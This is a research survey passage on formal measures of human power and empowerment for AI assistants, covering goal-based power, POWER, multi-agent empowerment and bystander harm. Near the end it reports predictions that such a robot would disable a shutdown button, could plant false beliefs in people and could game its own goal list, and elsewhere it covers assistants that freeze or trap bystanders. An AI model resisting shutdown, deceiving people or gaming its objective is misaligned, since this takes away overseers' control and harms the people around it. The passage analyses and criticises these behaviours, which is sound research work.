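*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes measuring a person's power by the goals they could attain. Instead of the person's actual goal, the robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. *Capability*, C(s, g), is the probability that the person would attain goal g from state s if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Heitzig and Potham combine the capabilities into a measure of *individual power*:

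I_h(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ is a number greater than 1 that gives extra weight to goals the person can reliably attain. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. They derive the formula from axioms, some of which resemble those for freedom of choice. For example, power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and adding an unattainable goal doesn't change it. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, their power is log₂ k, which is the counting rule applied to goals.

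Heitzig and Potham's measure of power penalises chance more heavily than empowerment does. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain goals has 1 bit of power. If each goal instead has a 50% chance of happening whatever the person does, they have −1 bit. If each of the random teleporter's 100 exits counts as a goal, a person there has −6.64 bits of power but zero empowerment. In their full framework, Heitzig and Potham keep power from falling below zero by requiring that every state already satisfies at least one goal on the list.

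The measure can also allow for human mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With 19 options, they have 2.40 bits of power. With 100 options, they pick the right one only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.50 bits. But their empowerment rises from 4.25 to 6.64 bits, because empowerment assumes the best possible use of the menu. A robot that maximised individual power would therefore offer 19 options. That menu is still long enough that the person would pick the wrong option 47% of the time, and a larger ζ would shorten it.

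The same reasoning can favour a robot that asks for confirmation. Suppose 10% of a person's commands are mistaken and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1%. If the robot obeys immediately, the person's capability for each of two goals is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly. Heitzig and Potham derive these behaviours from small mathematical models and have not tested them with people.

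### Averaging over possible rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses reward functions in place of a list of goals. Its measure, POWER, is the average value that an agent could obtain if it acted optimally for each of many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a randomly drawn reward function, and V*(s) is the greatest discounted total reward the agent could collect under R, starting from state s. The formula subtracts the reward in the current state because the agent can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. Turner and colleagues used the measure to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but one can also calculate it for a person.

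Suppose each place offers a random reward between 0 and 1, and a person has to choose one place and stay there. Their POWER is 0.50 with one place available, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three. Each new place adds less than the one before, because it is less likely to be the best. If a teleporter sends the person to one of 100 places at random and they have to stay there, their POWER is 0.50, the same as with only one place available.

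POWER depends heavily on which reward functions are averaged. The table shows the measures for the toggle board and the four rooms. Its POWER values assume unlimited time and almost no discounting.

| Measure | Board free, rooms blocked | Rooms open, board frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over three steps | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Individual power, with the four rooms as goals | −∞ | 2 bits |
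| POWER, with a random reward for every state | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| POWER, with a reward in only one of the four rooms | 0 | 1 |

If every state has its own random reward, the 128 settings of the board give the agent 128 chances of a high reward, so POWER ranks the board above the rooms, as empowerment does. It ranks the rooms higher only if the designer specifies that rewards occur only in the rooms. POWER also assumes optimal behaviour, so it does not account for mistakes, which individual power can include.

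### Who chooses the goals

Individual power is higher for the open rooms because somebody listed the rooms as goals and left out the toggles. If the toggles control the heating and nobody listed a warm hub as a goal, the robot can freeze the board without lowering the person's measured power. Empowerment would at least reflect the loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the list and do not cover goals outside it.

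The measure also depends on how the list divides up goals. Suppose a robot can keep open either the kitchen or three other rooms. If each room is one goal, the three rooms give 1.58 bits and the kitchen gives 0. If the list divides the kitchen into ten goals, such as standing by the sink or by the fridge, the kitchen scores higher, with 3.32 bits. The red and blue cars raise the same problem. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such choices can distort the measure or allow someone to manipulate it.

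They suggest avoiding the choice by making every possible state a goal, but then every setting of the toggles would be a goal too. Over three steps, without discounting, the free board would give 6 bits and the open rooms 2.32 bits. Empowerment based on the final reading gives the same values, so the robot would block the rooms again.

A robot that can influence its own list of goals might also raise its score without helping anyone. For example, a person who can attain only one goal has 0 bits of power. Adding three goals that come about whatever the person does raises this to 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising capability could game the list. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces convenient but inaccurate goals or models of human behaviour. Partly because the measure will miss some aspects of power, they propose that the robot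 favour higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a language model could supply the list of goals, since it has learned what people tend to want. The robot would then need no data about a particular person's goals, but the list might still omit unusual ones. They also describe a compromise with goal inference, in which the robot starts without knowing the person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that the person's behaviour suggests. If a person often adjusted the toggles, the robot would have evidence that they matter, provided that the list includes a goal involving the toggles and the robot has not already frozen the board.

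## When one agent's gain is another's loss

Two robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway that fits only one of them. Each can try to step in or stay where it is. If both try to step in at once, each has an equal chance of getting in, and the other stays where it is. Each robot senses only whether it is in the doorway.

If robot B never moves, robot A fully controls whether it ends up in the doorway, so A has 1 bit of empowerment. If B always steps in, half of A's attempts fail, and A's empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. The formula by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treats B's movements as noise, just as it would treat faulty wiring.

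A's empowerment therefore depends on what A assumes about B. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* assumes that all the agents test their influence at the same time. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise and adjusts its own action probabilities to transmit the most information. The calculation repeats until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own probabilities. At this equilibrium, each robot at the doorway steps in 43% of the time and has 0.60 bits of empowerment.

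### Sharing one channel

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, call the environment a "choke point" because all agents' actions affect any agent's sensors only through the same next state. They model this as a *multiple-access channel*, in which several senders share one receiver, and compare what a pair of agents can do with and without coordination.

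The doorway can end up empty, occupied by A, or occupied by B. Robots that choose independently sometimes collide, so together they can transmit at most 1.44 bits. If they follow a shared plan, they never collide and can select any of the three outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits.

Capdepuy and colleagues calculated the same two quantities for agents in a corridor who can move left, move right or stay. The agents cannot share a cell, and both see the whole corridor.

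| Empty cells between the agents | Independent actions (bits) | Coordinated actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

With two empty cells between them, the agents can't collide in one step, so coordination adds nothing. Coordination also adds nothing, at any distance, if the agents can't choose to stay still. They can still collide, but every combination of moves has results that no other combination produces, so the pair always has 2 bits of empowerment. A collision loses no information if the sensors show which move each agent tried.

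A shared signal lets agents take turns, so that each can act without interference on its own turn. This coordination doesn't give each agent extra freedom. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that once the information in the shared plan is subtracted, a pair of agents can transmit no more than it could without coordination. They expect agents that seek empowerment to start coordinating, or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other. Their analysis covers a single step, so it doesn't show how agents would reach such an arrangement.

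### Agents that maximise only their own empowerment

If A can lock B away from the doorway, A's empowerment rises from 0.60 bits to 1, and B's falls to zero. A's objective doesn't mention B, but A gains because B's freedom was a source of noise. A second doorway would also remove the interference and give both robots 1 bit. Selfish agents may end up dominating each other or keeping apart, depending on what their surroundings allow and how strong each one is.

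*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a simulation of two motorised pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic cord. Each agent senses its own angle and moves towards higher empowerment. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum usually swings upright and stays there, holding the weaker one down through the cord. If the motors are similar, both pendulums can reach the top, but each agent then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would.

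When the right-hand agent maximises the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left pendulum gets upright even with motors that are too weak to lift it when both agents are selfish.

A second simulation has 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without a drive for empowerment, they soon all move in one direction, and each loses control over its own heading. When each agent maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher. In another run, 99 agents act to increase one leader's freedom of direction. They give up their own by lining up with each other while the leader moves the opposite way.

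These agents know the equations of motion, and each chooses its next action as if the others would do nothing. The simulations show that selfish empowerment can lead to dominance, cooperation or separation, but two systems are too few to predict which outcome other systems will produce.

### Rewarding influence over teammates

Earlier work looked at influence between agents mainly as a way to make teams work better. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for changing what others do. At each step, agent k considers the other actions it could have taken and compares agent j's likely response to each. The reward is

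c = Σ D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

The sum runs over the other agents j, a is an action, and sⱼ is what agent j sees. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the reward is high when k's action shifts j's behaviour far from j's average behaviour. Over many steps, this amounts to rewarding the mutual information between the agents' actions.

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where agents collect apples and do best as a group if they restrain themselves or share the work. Groups with the reward collected significantly more than those without it. In one game, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movement that there was an apple they couldn't see.

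An agent can change a teammate's behaviour without helping it, for example by blocking its path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider uncooperative influence less likely when it comes only through messages, because listeners learn from their own rewards and can ignore messages that don't help.

The reward also requires the influencer to keep varying its actions, even after it has found the best one. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) avoids this requirement by using channel capacity. Its version of transfer empowerment measures the capacity from one agent's action to another agent's next action. This is high if the second agent would respond to a change in the first agent's action, whether or not the first ever changes it. The paper also defines *joint empowerment*,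 the capacity from all agents' combined actions to the next state. Joint empowerment takes less computation for large teams because it doesn't require a separate calculation for every pair of agents.

| Task and measure | Standard team training | Influence reward | Empowerment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener reaches the target, one symbol per landmark | 92.0% | 88.0% | 91.1% (transfer) |
| Listener reaches the target, too few symbols and hidden obstacles | 40.5% | 31.5% | 61.1% (transfer) |
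| Three agents each reach a different landmark | 80.5% | 61.9% | 95.9% (joint) |

Empowerment made no real difference to the easy communication task but helped considerably with the other two. In the third task, joint empowerment also reduced collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%, because agents that are about to collide have little room to manoeuvre. Van der Heiden and colleagues did not test the method with partners the agents had never met.

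The agents in these three tasks share one reward, so none can gain from another's loss. The results therefore don't show what happens when an agent works for only one of the people it affects.

### The bystander

Yang and colleagues studied that case with an assistant that serves one person, the *user*, in a space shared with a *bystander*. They measured how much the assistant disempowers the bystander as

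D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The reference assistant acts at random. If D_B is positive, the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with the random one.

Their theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. A *tradeoff action* is one that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two. The bystander loses overall if

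ηδ > ε

For example, three extra tradeoff actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by half a bit outweigh gains of up to 1 bit elsewhere. Knowing η, δ and ε already gives most of the answer, but the calculation does make clear that a shared bottleneck causes harm only if the assistant chooses to close it often enough.

The experiments used 400 randomly generated 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The simulated user and bystander walked to goals by the shortest path, and each goal reappeared elsewhere when reached. One kind of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and the other acted on the user's goal. Yang and colleagues call the second method goal inference, but according to their appendix, the assistant could observe the goal. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander was disempowered, with 100 grids per row.

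| What the assistant can do | Empowerment-maximising | Goal-inferring |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, except for the 96% figure, which has an error of 2 points. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The same grids produced different rates under different objectives, so the layout alone doesn't determine whether the bystander loses.

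If training made no systematic difference to the bystander, about half the grids would still show a loss, since one of two noisy estimates has to be lower. Most of the rates are close to this 50% baseline. Only the 96% is far above it, and in the cases with rates of 27% and 31%, the bystander was usually no worse off than with a random assistant.

In one of the worst cases, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and waited in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there. This case counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

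### Why freezing had opposite effects

Giving the goal-inferring assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58% to 96%. The rate for the empowerment-maximising assistant fell from 31% to 27%, well within the statistical error. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's progress, which freezing removes. The other assistant computes the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moves at random. In their view, this already accounts for the bystander's movements, so the assistant has less reason to stop them.

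They did not test this explanation, and the doorway example gives a reason to doubt it. A bystander who moves at random is still noise in the user's channel, so freezing them could raise the user's empowerment too. The reference may also matter, because an assistant that picks actions at random will presumably freeze the bystander sometimes, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison.

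Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment also misses some harm. Their program tries each possible first action for a person, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. The bystander's score therefore reflects where the assistant has put the boxes, but not what it would do next. The bystander would get the same score with an assistant that blocked every attempt to leave a room as with one that stepped aside, if both assistants started from the same position.

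The rates also depend on how the program generates the grids. It starts the user where boxes can trap them, so that the assistant has something to fix. The simulated people never learn to avoid the assistant, work around it or complain. The experiments show that helping one person can leave another worse off, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a home or an office.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

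One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which a person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, but the user's fell significantly.

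Yang and colleagues credit this objective to van der Heiden and colleagues, but van der Heiden's joint empowerment is a different quantity. It treats the whole group as a single agent instead of summing over two separate channels. For the two robots at equilibrium, the sum is 1.20 bits and joint empowerment is 1.58 bits.

Neither measure accounts for who has the influence. In a room with two people and two lamps, both measures give 2 bits whether each person controls one lamp or one person controls both. Weighting the people differently doesn't solve this, because it only changes whose influence the assistant would rather increase.

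### Aggregating power fairly

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* looks for a total that does depend on the distribution. It starts from individual power, the measure based on attainable goals, and requires the total to satisfy several axioms. The main ones are:

- Everyone counts equally, and more power for anyone raises the total.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, provided that it doesn't reverse their order.
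- Adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the total.
- Delaying everybody's goals equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher.

Together with some technical conditions, these lead to

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h in bits, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one has 2 bits and the other none, the total is −0.32. The measure therefore prefers that each person control one lamp.

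Someone with little power dominates the sum, which protects a person's last bit of choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k others who have 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and seven when ξ = 3. Above the limit, the protection ends. When ξ = 1, for example, the robot could justify taking one person's last bit by raising two others from 1 bit to 3.

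The total also falls whenever another person with limited power joins the population. In the example above, adding a third person with 1 bit lowers it from 0 to −0.58, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham say population ethics is likely to become an issue in large settings, but they don't resolve it.

They then combine the totals over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ ]

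P is the total at each future time t, and γ discounts later times. A positive η penalises swings between low and high power over time, and a positive ρ penalises uncertainty. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore or reward these swings and uncertainty, so Heitzig and Potham's choice of the cautious versions is a value judgement, not a consequence of the axioms.

### What such a robot would do

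Heitzig and Potham's predictions about groups are also untested, and most rest on informal argument. They predict that a robot dividing money between two people will split it equally if each person's power grows in proportion to what they receive. The robot may give everything to one person if half the amount is useless, as with a medicine that works only at a full dose.

The robot would also make binding promises. People can plan better if they know what it will do, so it gains by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. It would follow social norms that help people predict one another. It would hesitate to give someone the means to harm themselves, and would hesitate even more to give them the means to harm other people.

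A less reassuring prediction is that a robot doing research might gain more power than the people it informs, because only the robot can understand some of the findings. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would lead to a worse result, such as mutual distrust that stops them from cooperating. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe and what the robot expects.

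Whether the robot lets a person switch it off depends on how useful it is. A pause button gives the person 1 more bit, the choice between having the robot on or off, but the person loses the robot's help while it is paused. A button that destroys the robot makes that loss permanent, so the robot would usually disable it. In the paper's example, a person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot leaves the pause button working if the chance of the person using it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

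That threshold appears to be far too generous. The proof raises the number of bits to a power, but the objective puts the number of bits in the exponent, which makes a loss of 10 bits count for much more. With the objective as defined and ξ = η = 1, the robot would disable the button unless the chance of a pause was below about 1 in 1,000. Lower values of ξ and η make it tolerate a higher chance of a pause, so the higher values that protect people with little power also make the robot harder to pause.

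This objective would count the bystander in Yang and colleagues' grids as much as the user, even if the user had bought the assistant. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative in which the robot serves one person but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce the population's power in the long run. This rule limits the total loss but doesn't limit each person's. With ξ = 1, it could still let a bystander's power fall from 1 bit to half a bit if the user's rose from 1 bit to 3.
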